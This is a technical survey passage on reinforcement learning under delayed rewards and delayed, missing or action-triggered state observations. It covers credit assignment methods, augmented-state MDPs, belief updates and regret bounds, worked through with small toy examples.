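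Han and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to learn to walk or reach, with a reward every 15 to 20 steps. It learned faster and more reliably than soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm, and than a single recurrent network for the whole of $Q$. With a reward every 20 steps, it performed almost as well as an agent that received a reward at every step. RUDDER learned slowly on these tasks. Han and colleagues attribute this to the PPO algorithm it uses, which can't reuse old episodes.

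### Judging an action by what followed

Hindsight credit assignment looks back from a finished episode. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a version that asks how likely it is that the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, given that the episode ended with return $z$. The credit is

$$A(s,a,z) = \Big(1 - \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{h(a \mid s, z)}\Big)\, z$$

where $h(a \mid s,z)$ is this backward probability, which the learner estimates from its records. If knowing the outcome doesn't change the probability of the action, the fraction is 1 and the credit is 0.

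In the 20-step game with random play, a total of 13 means that any given answer was right with probability $13/20 = 0.65$. The credit for a right answer is then $(1 - 0.5/0.65) \times 13 = 3$. For a total of $z$, the credit is $z - 10$. This averages 0.5, the correct advantage, but its standard deviation is still 2.18 because conditioning on the total removes none of the noise from the other 19 answers.

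In counterfactual credit assignment, the learner looks for features of the rest of the episode that help predict the return but don't depend on the action under study. It treats their effect on the return as luck and subtracts it. In the 20-step game, the ideal feature is the number of right answers on the other 19 steps, because subtracting it from the total leaves exactly 1 or 0 for the step under study. Computing that number requires knowing the side at each of those 19 steps.

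Li and colleagues replay recorded episodes with some actions changed. While the state and action match the record, the replay reuses the recorded next state and reward. Once they differ, it draws new ones. The credit for an action is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages a player's contribution over all the groups the player could join, with the episode's actions as the players. The method requires the state at every step to determine whether the replay has left the recorded path.

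Their hardest test for late rewards was a lock that opens only after a series of correct moves. At each position, the agent could also quit for a smaller immediate reward, worth about half as much. Every training run began with one successful episode in memory, so the agent didn't have to find the solution by chance and only had to learn from it. With 15 moves, all the earlier methods they tested failed, including PPO, RUDDER and the hindsight and counterfactual methods. Their own method still worked, though its success rate fell as the lock grew longer.

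The method needed fewer episodes of the lock task but not fewer simulated steps overall, because each real episode came with 16 simulated replays. In a separate test without random noise in the rewards, several older methods did as well or better.

### Shaping, relabelling and exploration bonuses

Three further techniques often appear in work on sparse rewards. Potential-based reward shaping gives the agent extra reward for progress. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$ that scores each state, and the agent receives an additional $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ at each step. Over an episode of $T$ steps, these terms cancel in pairs:

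$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If $\Phi$ is 0 at the end of the episode, every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so the best policy stays the same.

In the 30-state row, $\Phi$ could be minus the distance to the rewarded right end. Without discounting, each move to the right then earns an immediate extra reward of 1. In the two-sided game, a $\Phi$ that depends only on the side doesn't help, because the agent's answers never change the side, so $\Phi$ would have to include the running score.

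Shaping also leaves the original late reward in place. Arjona-Medina and colleagues compared shaping with their method, RUDDER, on a task in which only the first two of 20 moves mattered. The right pair gave a reward of −50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other pair gave 50 immediately and nothing later. RUDDER learned this task much faster than the shaping methods, and its advantage grew with the delay.

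Hindsight goal relabelling lets a learner use failed episodes. Suppose a robot tries to reach the exit of a maze but ends up in a side room. The learner stores the episode twice, once with the exit as the goal and once with the side room as the goal. The second copy counts as a success and shows how to reach that room. The value function takes the goal as an extra input, $Q(s,a,g)$, so what the agent learns about one goal can help with nearby goals. The method needs a record of the states visited, including the final one. It doesn't help in the two-sided game, where the agent's actions can't change the state of the world.

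Exploration bonuses affect which episodes the agent collects. A common form adds $\beta/\sqrt{N(s)}$ to the reward, where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ so far and $\beta$ sets the strength. Rarely visited states give a larger bonus, so the agent keeps moving into new parts of the world instead of wandering near the start. The learner has to recognise a state to count its visits.

Pignatelli and colleagues treat finding the first rewarded episode as an exploration problem and learning from it as a credit assignment problem. It is still unknown how many rewarded episodes a credit assignment method needs before it starts to find the best policy.

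### Language models as judges and as learners

Since 2025, some researchers have used language models to assign credit. Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee (2026), in *Beyond Temporal Proximity*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a finished episode and asked which earlier events explained the outcome. Their method then moves the reward to those events in proportion to the weights the model assigned. It can repeat this for each event to credit the steps that made that event possible.

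One example comes from Crafter, a game of gathering materials and making tools. An agent received a reward of 4 at the end of an episode for collecting wood, making a wooden sword and collecting stone. The first round of explanation moved the reward to these three achievements. The second kept the total at 4 but moved part of it back to placing a table and making a wooden pickaxe, which had earned no reward.

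Corcoll and colleagues tested a single round of redistribution in Crafter, with all the reward at the end of the episode. PPO scored close to a random player. They also tested LaRe, a 2025 method in which a language model helps to build a hidden reward function that the learner fits to the episode's return. The two methods performed similarly when episodes lasted at most 150 steps, but at 1,000 steps learners trained with the explanations earned about twice the return of those trained with LaRe. The language model supplies general knowledge of how tools and materials relate, so the learner doesn't have to discover this by trial and error. That advantage may shrink in an unfamiliar environment.

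Language models can also be the learners. An agent that completes a task through a long series of tool calls often gets only one reward, for final success. Selvakumar describes a common way to train on it. The agent attempts the same task $K$ times, and each attempt is compared with the average of the others:

$$A^{(k)} = G^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne k} G^{(j)}$$

$G^{(k)}$ is the return of attempt $k$, and every token the model wrote in that attempt receives the same advantage $A^{(k)}$. If one of four attempts succeeds, all its tokens, including any mistakes, get +1, and all the tokens of the failed attempts get −1/3. As with the 20-step total, useful actions receive higher advantages on average, but each action's advantage includes noise from all the others.

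Selvakumar instead gives extra weight to the turns in which a tool call changed something, such as the contents of an account. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that an agent completes through app tools, a 7-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 0.458, against 0.354 with uniform credit. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks of medium difficulty. Each method had only one training run, so chance could explain some of the difference. Selvakumar presents the result as a demonstration rather than a statistical confirmation.

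*TAMTRL* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trains models to answer questions about documents too long to read in one pass. The model reads one chunk at a time and rewrites its notes after each, and only the final answer earns a reward. To score a turn, the method gives a second copy of the model the question, the old notes and only the relevant parts of the chunk, then measures the probability that copy assigns to the new notes. It rescales this score to between 0 and 1 and sets it to 0 if the final answer was wrong.

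Wang and colleagues report better results than strong baselines on seven benchmarks, with models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. The scoring copy relies on annotations marking the relevant passages, and the model doesn't have these annotations when it answers questions after training. A wrong final answer still cancels the credit for every turn, even those in which the model took good notes.

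## Delayed state observation: deciding from an old state and the actions since

Credit assignment methods learn from recorded episodes, so they can still use a state that arrives a few steps late, but an agent that has to act now can't wait for that state. In the second version of the two-sided game, the agent has to name the current side when the latest side it knows is from five steps ago.

### The augmented state

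Under a constant observation delay of $d$ steps, the agent chooses its action $a_t$ knowing the states up to $s_{t-d}$ and nothing newer. It also remembers its own actions. The augmented state puts the newest known state together with the actions the agent has chosen since:

$$x_t = (s_{t-d},\; a_{t-d},\; a_{t-d+1},\; \dots,\; a_{t-1})$$

Lee and Jamieson (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Strategy for Delayed Observations in Online Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a six-step episode with a delay of two, in which the agent sees the first state immediately:

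| Step | Newest known state | Actions since |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s_1$ | none |
| 2 | $s_1$ | $a_1$ |
| 3 | $s_1$ | $a_1, a_2$ |
| 4 | $s_2$ | $a_2, a_3$ |
| 5 | $s_3$ | $a_3, a_4$ |
| 6 | $s_4$ | $a_4, a_5$ |

At step 4 the agent learns $s_2$ and drops $a_1$ from the list, because $s_2$ already includes the effect of $a_1$.

Augmented states have the Markov property. After the agent chooses $a_t$, the next augmented state is $x_{t+1} = (s_{t-d+1}, a_{t-d+1}, \dots, a_t)$. The agent knows the action part in advance, since it only drops the oldest action and adds the new one. The only uncertain part is $s_{t-d+1}$, and its probability depends on the state and action just before it:

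$$\Pr(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t) = P(s_{t-d+1} \mid s_{t-d}, a_{t-d})$$

This holds for every $x_{t+1}$ with the right list of actions, and every other $x_{t+1}$ has probability 0. Both $s_{t-d}$ and $a_{t-d}$ belong to $x_t$, so anything older adds no information. The problem is therefore an ordinary MDP with $x$ in place of $s$, so the Bellman equations apply and some optimal policy depends only on $x_t$. Liotet traces the use of augmented states to solve delayed problems to a 1972 article in the journal *Operations Research*.

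The new MDP also needs a reward function, but the reward for $a_t$ depends on the unseen state $s_t$. One choice is the expected reward given $x_t$. Another is to count the reward of step $t-d$ at step $t$, when the agent observes $s_{t-d}$. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, prove that both choices give every policy the same expected total reward, provided that counting continues after the episode ends until the last rewards are included. The second choice is more convenient for learning because it doesn't require predicting several steps ahead.

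### The belief over the present state

To compute the belief, the agent starts from the newest known state and follows its own actions forward. Let $b_0$ assign probability 1 to $s_{t-d}$. Then, for $i = 0, 1, \dots, d-1$,

$$b_{i+1}(s') = \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a_{t-d+i})\, b_i(s)$$

and $b_d$ is the belief over the present state. This is the Bayes update from the POMDP without its correction factor, because the agent has no observation of the steps in between.

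In the 30-state row, suppose the agent last observed state 12 and has since moved right, right, left, right and right. Without failures it would now be at state 15. Each move right has a 1/30 chance of taking it left instead, so the belief gives state 15 a probability of $(29/30)^4 \approx 0.87$. State 13, which takes one failure, has a probability of 0.12, and states further left share the remaining 0.01.

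In the two-sided world, the agent's answers don't affect the state, so only the old side and its age matter. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the world is on the last seen side $i$ steps later. It is there if it was there a step earlier and stayed, or if it was on the other side and flipped:

$$q_{i+1} = 0.9\,q_i + 0.1\,(1-q_i) = 0.1 + 0.8\,q_i$$

Subtracting ½ from both sides gives $q_{i+1} - \tfrac12 = 0.8\,(q_i - \tfrac12)$, so the advantage over a coin toss shrinks by a fifth at every step. Since $q_0 = 1$,

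$$q_d = \frac{1 + 0.8^d}{2}$$

This is always above ½, so the best answer is the last seen side, and $q_d$ is the best possible accuracy:

| Delay in steps | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.51 |

When the side is observed five steps late, the best agent earns 0.66 per step, compared with 1 when only the reward is five steps late. The agent earning 0.66 already knows the flip probability and the rules exactly, so more practice can't help it.

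Liotet shows with a small example that an agent can lose reward if it forgets $x_t$ once it has computed the belief. The delay is two steps, and the agent's early actions send the world along one of two routes. Both end in state $s$ or $s'$ with equal probability, so the belief over the present state is the same for both. On the first route, the random transition happens at the last step, and the agent learns the result only after choosing two more actions. On the second, it happens one step earlier, so the agent learns the result before choosing the second of those actions. An agent that uses the augmented state knows which route it is on and earns 13.75 on average. One that uses only the belief has to choose the first of those actions the same way on both routes and earns at most 12.5.

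The belief over $s_t$ leaves out the earlier states that the agent has yet to observe. For the delayed problem to be a POMDP whose beliefs are sufficient for acting, the hidden state must be the whole sequence of states from $s_{t-d}$ to $s_t$.

### The reward that no policy recovers

Chen and colleagues define the gap as the expected return of the best policy that sees the present state, minus that of the best policy under delay. Because both policies are optimal, the gap doesn't include mistakes made while learning.

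Their upper bound on the gap has two parts. The first compares two averages over the belief:

$$\sum_s b(s \mid x)\,\max_a r(s,a) \;-\; \max_a \sum_s b(s \mid x)\, r(s,a)$$

The left side is the expected value when the agent knows the state and picks the best action for it, and the right side is the expected value when it must pick one action for all the possible states. The left side is never smaller, and decision theorists call the difference the expected value of perfect information. In the two-sided world at delay five, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.66, so the agent loses 0.34 per step.

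The second part of the bound accounts for the two best policies reaching different states because they act differently. It is twice the total variation distance between their distributions over augmented states. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event.

Chen and colleagues assume that the best policies collect the largest immediate reward at every step. This is true in the two-sided world but not in a maze, where the comparison has to use the undelayed action values $Q^*(s,a)$ instead of $r(s,a)$. An agent in augmented state $x$ loses at least the resulting difference at that step, whichever action it takes.

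Uncertainty about the current state does no harm when the same action is best in every likely state. This makes one of Chen and colleagues' experiments hard to interpret. They used a row of 20 states with a reward in the two middle ones, and computed the best policies with and without delay. As they raised the delay parameter from 1 to 4, the measured gap between the two policies over ten steps rose from 0.002 to 0.21 when moves were nearly deterministic, and from 0.007 to 0.33 when moves were more random. But in the task they describe, one action leads towards the middle from every state, so an agent could repeat it without seeing anything. The gap may arise because they started the episodes with random actions.

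#### Deterministic worlds

The loss disappears if transitions are deterministic, because each state and action then has only one possible next state. The agent can work out the present state exactly from $s_{t-d}$ and its actions since then, so the belief gives that state a probability of 1 and the two averages are equal.

A variant of the two-sided world shows this. If the side flips with probability $p$ at each step, the same derivation gives a best accuracy of

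$$\frac{1 + |1-2p|^d}{2}$$

When $p = 0$, the world never changes, so accuracy is 1 at any delay. Accuracy is also 1 when $p = 1$, because the side changes at every step and the agent only has to count the steps since the state it observed. When $p = 0.5$, a single step of delay leaves the agent guessing. The loss in accuracy therefore depends on how predictable the world is as well as on the length of the delay.

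#### One step too late

One extra step of delay can cause a large loss. Chen and colleagues construct a task with two states and two actions in which the first state is random and stays the same through step $d+1$. Only that step has a reward, which is 1 if the action matches the state. With a delay of $d$, the agent observes the first state at step $d+1$, in time to choose the matching action, so it loses nothing. With a delay of $d+1$, it observes the state one step too late, and every policy is right half the time.

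The gap thus jumps from 0 to ½. Over $K$ episodes, the average gap is at least $\tfrac12 - \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/(2K)}$ with probability $1-\delta$. The square root term accounts for lucky guesses and is about 0.04 for 1,000 episodes and $\delta = 0.05$.

The agent loses reward in this task even though the transitions before the decision are deterministic, because it hasn't received any state when it has to choose. The guarantee for deterministic worlds requires at least one known state. A similar jump can occur mid-episode if the world changes at random at one step and then stays the same until a decision $d$ steps later.

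#### Longer delays never help

Liotet proves that the best return under a longer delay is never higher than under a shorter one. An agent with a delay of two can ignore the newest three states and do what the best agent with a delay of five would do, so it can match that agent's return.

The proof requires the delayed and undelayed agents to start in the same way, which experiments don't always ensure. A delayed agent needs some initial actions to take before any state arrives, and researchers often draw them at random. Liotet gives the example of a task whose reward is the agent's speed and whose only action is to accelerate. If the initial actions are taken before the agent gets control, the delayed agent starts out faster than the undelayed one and earns more. Returns measured at different delays are therefore comparable only if the agents start in comparable ways.

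### Late actions

An agent whose actions take effect $k$ steps late decides from the same information as one whose observations arrive $k$ steps late, even though the first agent sees the present state. With the action delay, the agent chooses the action for step $t$ at step $t-k$, when it knows $s_{t-k}$ and the $k$ actions it has already chosen that will take effect before step $t$. With the observation delay, the agent chooses the action at step $t$ itself, but it knows only $s_{t-k}$ and the $k$ actions it has taken since.

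In the two-sided world, suppose the agent sees the side immediately but its answer counts only five steps later. It has to predict the side five steps ahead, and if it answers with the current side, it is right with probability 0.66, as before.

Action delays and observation delays add up. If an action takes three steps to take effect and a state takes two steps to arrive, the agent chooses the action for step $t$ at step $t-3$, when the newest state it knows is $s_{t-5}$. This is the same as having an observation delay of five steps and no action delay.

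Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht showed the equivalence for a single agent in a task that never ends. Sintes and colleagues extended it to tasks of any length and to teams of agents with different constant delays, where each agent uses its own full record of observations and actions. For every joint policy under one kind of delay, they construct a joint policy under the other that gives the same probability to every sequence of states, observations and actions. The best achievable return is therefore the same under both kinds of delay, whether it is measured as total, average or discounted reward.

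Observation and action delays are equivalent only if the agent can choose the first $k$ actions in both cases. In many physical systems with an action delay, the agent's actions have no effect during the first $k$ steps. An agent with an observation delay can wait out those steps or act immediately, so it has more options. Sintes and colleagues tested this on a grid where two agents, one with no delay and one with a delay of three, had to reach their targets. The reward was −1 per step and 10 at the end. The average return was −1 under an observation delay and −4 under an action delay where the delayed agent could not affect the first three steps. The difference matches the −1 reward for each of those steps.

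#### The same best policies, but different learning

Sintes and colleagues find that action delays and observation delays affect learning differently, although the best policies match. One-step TD learning pairs the reward that has just arrived with the action the agent has just chosen. Under an action delay of $k$ steps, that action hasn't taken effect yet, and the reward belongs to an action from $k$ steps earlier. Sintes and colleagues prove that the updates are then the same as under an observation delay of $k$ steps with rewards that also arrive $k$ steps late. An agent with delayed actions therefore has a credit assignment problem as well as old information about the state.

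The second problem has a simple solution, because the delay has a known length. The learner stores the last $k$ transitions and updates its estimate for each one when the right reward arrives. In the grid task, this gave the same learning curve as under observation delay. The fix is less exact for algorithms such as SARSA, which learn the value of the policy they are currently using, because the stored actions come from a slightly older policy. The resulting bias grows with the delay.

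The augmented state can also fail when several agents affect each other. Sintes and colleagues reran the grid task with a rule that agents couldn't come too close to each other. An agent's own last position and actions no longer determined the probabilities of its next position, because the other agent might be in the way. Learning was noisier and ended with a worse joint policy under observation delay than under action delay. They warn that another task could give the opposite result.

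In a last experiment, Sintes and colleagues used the equivalence for training. They trained two simulated walking robots to carry a package together, using PPO under observation delay only, and then tested the same policies under an action delay of equal length without further training. The average return over 300 episodes hardly changed. The theory for augmented states doesn't guarantee this result, because the robots clearly affect each other in this task. The return fell under both kinds of delay as the delay got longer.

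### Too many states to plan over

Augmented states give an exact solution, but there can be very many of them, since each combination of a last seen state and $d$ actions needs its own, for a total of $|S|\,|A|^d$. With 100 states and 4 actions, this is 102,400 at a delay of 5 and about 105 million at a delay of 10. Derman and colleagues show that policy iteration, a standard planning method, takes time exponential in the delay when it runs on augmented states.

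Some delayed problems can be solved with far fewer states than the augmented MDP has. At delay five, the two-sided world has 64 augmented states, but the agent needs only two because it can ignore its past answers. No method can shrink every problem like this. Walsh, Nouri and colleagues prove in *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* (2007) that the smallest equivalent MDP without delay can need a number of states that grows as $|A|^d$. In an ordinary MDP with $n$ states, one action can lead to at most $n$ different distributions over next states. A delayed problem can have a different distribution for each possible list of past actions, and it then needs a state for each list.

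Walsh and colleagues also prove that planning under a constant delay is NP-hard. The planner knows all the probabilities and rewards, and has to decide whether some policy reaches a given expected return from a given start. The proof starts from a related problem in which the agent never observes anything, so it has to fix its whole sequence of actions in advance. Deciding whether a good enough sequence exists is NP-complete. Walsh and colleagues turn any such problem with $k$ steps into a problem with a delay of $k$, so that the agent commits to all $k$ actions before the first useful state arrives. They copy each state once per step and scale up the later rewards to cancel the discount. An algorithm that planned in polynomial time for every delayed problem would therefore also solve the problem without observations in polynomial time, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

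Planning is easy again if transitions are deterministic. The planner solves the undelayed MDP, works out the present state from the last seen one, and takes the best action there. Walsh and colleagues show that this is exact and takes polynomial time. They also analyse the same shortcut for worlds with a little randomness, where the most likely next state has a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The planner then pretends that the most likely outcome always happens, and its estimate of the best value is off by at most

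$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards up to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the error is at most 0.9, on a scale where the best possible value is 10. In the two-sided world $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and the limit is 9, which is too loose to be useful. The shortcut still picks the best answer there, since it names the last seen side, but it expects to be right every time.

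### What the agent has to learn

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to learn them as well. Relative to an agent that sees the present state, its total loss over $K$ episodes from the same start is

$$K \cdot \text{gap} + \text{regret}(K)$$

Regret here is the loss relative to the best policy under the same delay. The first term grows by the same amount in every episode. The second grows more slowly than $K$ for a good learning algorithm, so the average regret per episode falls towards zero. Training therefore reduces only the second term's average per episode.

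Learning is easier than planning, despite the many augmented states, because the transitions between them all come from the same one-step probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are only 400 state-action pairs, compared with 409,600 pairs of augmented state and action at a delay of 5. Each observed transition improves the estimate for all 256 augmented states that begin with the same state and action. Walsh and colleagues used this to show that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially, even though planning with the learned model can still take exponential time. In their experiments, planning over augmented states became infeasible beyond a delay of five.

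Chen and colleagues turned this idea into a regret bound. Their algorithm estimates the one-step probabilities, adds a bonus for pairs it has rarely tried and plans on the augmented states. For a constant delay of $d$ steps and episodes of $H$ steps, the regret is at most of order

$$(d+1)^{5/2}\sqrt{H^3 S A K}$$

up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly grows with $K$. The numbers of states and actions enter in the same way as without delay, and there is no factor of $A^d$. At a delay of five, however, the bound is 88 times its undelayed value. The same method also works when the delay varies at random, as long as the states arrive in order. States that never arrive require a different analysis.

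Their lower bound is of order $H\sqrt{d\,SAK}$, for episodes at least twice as long as the delay. It grows with the delay but doesn't prove that delay makes learning harder, because learning without delay in their setting already has an unavoidable regret of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, which is larger. In that setting, transition probabilities can differ from one step of the episode to the next.

Lee and Jamieson settled the question for worlds whose transition probabilities stay the same throughout an episode. Without delay, the best possible regret there is of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$. They prove that a delay of $d$ steps raises it to

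$$H\sqrt{d\,SAK}$$

and that no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. A delay of five therefore raises the regret by a factor of about 2.2, and a delay four times as long only doubles it. The exponential number of augmented states remains in the planning step of their algorithm.

They also show that the delay matters less when each action has few possible outcomes. If an action can lead to at most $B$ different next states and the agent knows the delay distribution, the factor $d$ in the upper bound becomes the smaller of $d$ and $B$. In the two-sided world $B$ is 2, so the delay raises this bound by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$, however long the delay is.

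## Irregular, missing and purchased observations

Under a constant delay, every state arrives and the agent always knows how old its newest one is. Many real measurements are less regular. *Learning to Compress Time-to-Control* (2026), a paper on managing chronic disease, gives examples. Home monitors can report blood pressure or glucose daily or almost continuously. Patients take the HbA1c test, a measure of long-term blood sugar, about every three months, and kidney-function results come at varying intervals.

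The age of information is the number of steps since the newest known state was the true one. A constant delay of $d$ steps keeps the age at $d$, while in other arrangements it varies:

| Arrangement | Which states arrive | Age of the newest known state |
|---|---|---|
| Constant delay | All, $d$ steps late | Always $d$ |
| Random delay | All, each after its own delay | Varies unpredictably |
| Random loss | Some at once, the others never | Grows by 1 per step, returns to 0 at each arrival |
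| Periodic observation | Every $m$-th state at once, the others never | Cycles from 0 to $m-1$ |
| Action-triggered observation | Those that the agent's own actions reveal | Depends partly on the agent |

A state that never arrives is a missing observation. Random loss happens, for example, when a radio link drops some of its messages.

The augmented state, made of the newest known state and the actions since, still contains everything the agent needs, but its length now changes from step to step. When observations are lost at random, the length has no upper limit, so there are infinitely many augmented states. Chen and Liew (2023), in *Intermittently Observable Markov Decision Processes*, arrange them in a tree and cut the tree down to a finite size for planning. Cutting it is reasonable because long gaps are rare. If each state arrives with probability 0.2, the newest known state is 20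 or more steps old only about 1% of the time.

### Time stamps and arrival out of order

When delays are random, the state of step 14 can arrive before the state of step 13, or both can arrive together. *Blind Decision Making* (Agarwal and Aggarwal, 2020) therefore assumes that each state carries a time stamp or a sequence number, as packets in communication networks do.

The stamp can change the best action. In the variant of the two-sided world where the side flips with probability 0.9, suppose each arriving state is equally likely to be one or two steps old. An agent that can read the age names the opposite side after one step and the same side after two, and is right with probability 0.9 and 0.82 respectively, or 0.86 on average. An agent that doesn't know the age and judges only by the latest arrival does best to always name the opposite side, which is right with probability 0.54.

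If states have timestamps, receiving them out of order doesn't affect the choice of action in a fully observed MDP. If the agent already knows state 14 when state 13 arrives, the Markov property makes state 13 useless for predicting the current state. State 13 is still useful for learning, because it completes the record of two transitions, from 12 to 13 and from 13 to 14.

The order does matter when the observations are noisy. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) points out that an agent in a POMDP can't rely on the latest observation alone. With the two-sided world's noisy sensor, a late reading of "left" for step 13 raises the belief in left at step 14 from 0.8 to 0.92, as if the readings had arrived in order. The agent has to insert the late reading in its proper place in the sequence and recompute the beliefs that follow.

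Some researchers assume that the agent uses observations in order. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) lets the agent use a state only after it has received and used all the earlier ones. This can waste information. Suppose state 14 arrives at step 15 while state 13 is still on its way. The agent must answer from state 12, which is right with probability 0.756, although an answer from state 14 would be right with probability 0.9.

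Chen and colleagues also assume that states arrive in order, with at most one new state per step. The newest known state therefore advances by at most one step at a time, so its age can grow but never shrink within an episode. After one long delay, the agent stays behind until the episode ends. Their augmented state also includes the number of steps since the last arrival, because the waiting time affects the chance that the next state arrives now. A state that arrives after the episode can't affect any decision in it, so delays can be capped at the episode length, and their regret bound covers delays of any length.

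### Why the average age does not fix the loss

It would be convenient if the average age determined how much reward an agent loses, but it doesn't. In the two-sided world, an agent whose newest state has age $n$ is right with probability $(1+0.8^n)/2$. Suppose each state arrives at once with probability 0.2 and is otherwise lost. The age is then $n$ with probability $0.2 \times 0.8^n$, so the average age is $0.8/0.2 = 4$, and the average accuracy is

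$$\frac12 + \frac12\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} 0.2 \cdot 0.8^n \cdot 0.8^n = \frac12 + \frac12 \cdot \frac{0.2}{1-0.64} \approx 0.778$$

Other arrangements with the same average age give different results:

| Arrangement | Average age | States that arrive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant delay of 4 steps | 4 | All | 0.705 |
| Every ninth state, at once | 4 | 1 in 9 | 0.740 |
| Each state at once with probability 0.2 | 4 | 1 in 5 | 0.778 |

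The agent with the constant delay eventually receives every state, yet it does worst.

The reason is the shape of the accuracy curve, which drops steeply at low ages and then flattens out. Going from age 4 to age 0 raises the accuracy by 0.295, while going from age 4 to age 8 lowers it by only 0.121. An agent that spends half its time at age 0 and half at age 8 is right with probability 0.792, against 0.705 at a constant 4. Mathematicians call a curve of this shape convex. Jensen's inequality states that for any convex function $f$ and random age $N$,

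$$\mathbb{E}[f(N)] \;\ge\; f(\mathbb{E}[N])$$

so varying the age around a fixed average can only help.

When the number of observations is fixed instead of the average age, evenly spaced observations give higher accuracy than irregular ones. An agent that sees every fifth state has an average age of 2 and an accuracy of 0.836, compared with 0.778 for one that sees a random fifth of the states. Random observations sometimes come close together, where the extra state adds little, and sometimes leave long gaps.

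The accuracy curve also isn't convex in every task. Suppose that in the task from Chen and colleagues, the reward that depends on the first state comes at step 5. With a constant delay of 4, the state arrives just in time, so the agent is always right. If the delay is instead 0 or 8 with equal probability, its average is still 4, but the state arrives too late half the time and accuracy drops to 0.75.

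Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling to Achieve the Goal*, found a similar mismatch in a simulated network. Each message took either one step or ten, at random, and the agent decided when to request the next sample of the state. Requesting one at every step would only have created a queue. One policy timed its requests to minimise the average age of its information, and another to minimise the cost of the resulting decisions. The age-minimising policy didn't always have the lowest cost, even though it chose the best actions for its sampling times.

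A better summary is the average of a penalty that depends on age. *Information Aging through Queues* (2018) derives the best sampling times for any penalty that never decreases with age. In the two-sided world, the right penalty at age $n$ is $(1-0.8^n)/2$, and its average equals the loss per step.

Even that fails if the timing of messages depends on the state. Suppose a sender watches the two-sided world and transmits the new side only when it flips. The last message is nine steps old on average, yet an agent that knows this rule is always right, because silence means that nothing has changed. If the sender transmitted equally often but at random times, the agent's accuracy would be 0.679. *On the Role of Age and Semantics of Information in Remote Estimation* (Luo and Pappas, 2025) studies a sender with a limit on how often it may transmit. The sender did better when it considered both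 the age of the receiver's information and how long the receiver's estimate had been wrong than when it considered only one of them.

### Learning when some states never arrive

For missing states, Chen and colleagues assume that each state and its reward either arrive together immediately or never arrive. The probability of arrival, called the observation rate, is at least $\lambda$ at every step and doesn't depend on the state. The agent knows when a state is missing.

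Without this independence, a gap can be informative. If a sensor in the two-sided world worked on the left and failed on the right, a blank reading would reveal the side. *Missingness-MDPs* (2026) analyses problems like this, in which parts of the state can be missing from an observation. In a general POMDP, past records aren't enough to learn how observations depend on states. They are enough for certain kinds of missingness, and the paper's method then finds, with a chosen probability, a policy whose return is within a chosen distance of the best.

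Chen and colleagues prove two regret bounds, both relative to the best policy that misses states at the same rate. The more general one is, for small $\lambda$ and up to logarithmic factors, of order

$$\frac{1}{\lambda^2}\sqrt{H^3 S^2 A K}$$

The factor $\lambda^2$ appears because the learner can estimate a one-step transition only when it sees two consecutive states. At an observation rate of 0.5, it sees both ends of one transition in four, and at a rate of 0.2, one in 25. If states are only delayed, the learner eventually records every transition. The bound also grows in proportion to the number of states $S$, while the bound for delayed states grows with $\sqrt S$.

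Their sharper bound removes this extra dependence on $S$ if states rarely go missing. For some $v > 0$, the observation rate must be at least $1 - A^{-(1+v)}$. The regret is then of order

$$H^4\sqrt{SAK} + S^2\sqrt{H^9 K^{1/(1+v)}}$$

With five actions and $v = 1$, the observation rate must be at least 0.96. The first term exceeds the second only after roughly $S^{3(1+v)/v}$ episodes, so the improvement matters only in very long runs. For a world with 20 states and $v = 1$, that is $20^6$, or 64 million, episodes.

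Each further missing state multiplies the number of possible action lists by the number of actions, $A$, but multiplies the chance of a gap that long by at most $1-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the observation rate. If $A(1-\lambda)$ is below 1, the long lists are too rare to add much regret. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the learning problem changes qualitatively at $\lambda = 1 - 1/A$, which is 0.8 with five actions, and leave open what happens below that rate.

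### Observations that the agent's actions trigger

In the models so far, the agent's choices don't affect which states are lost. In *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations*, Ryabchenko and Mou (2025) give each action $a$ its own probability $\beta(a)$ of revealing the next state. A doctor, for example, may choose between an invasive test that shows the patient's condition accurately and a safer one that shows less. The agent learns the total reward since the previous observation only when a state appears, so the individual rewards can't reveal the state early.

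Let $x$ be the augmented state, $b(\cdot \mid x)$ the belief it implies, and $xa$ the augmented state with action $a$ added to the list. The Bellman equation for the best policy is

$$V^*(x) = \max_a \Big[ \sum_s b(s \mid x)\, r(s,a) + \gamma\,\beta(a) \sum_{s'} b(s' \mid xa)\, V^*(s') + \gamma\,\big(1-\beta(a)\big)\, V^*(xa) \Big]$$

The agent collects the expected reward for its action. With probability $\beta(a)$ it then sees the new state $s'$ and continues from there with an empty action list. Otherwise it continues from the longer list $xa$. Ryabchenko and Mou prove that, as in an ordinary MDP, this equation has exactly one solution and that some policy achieves it.

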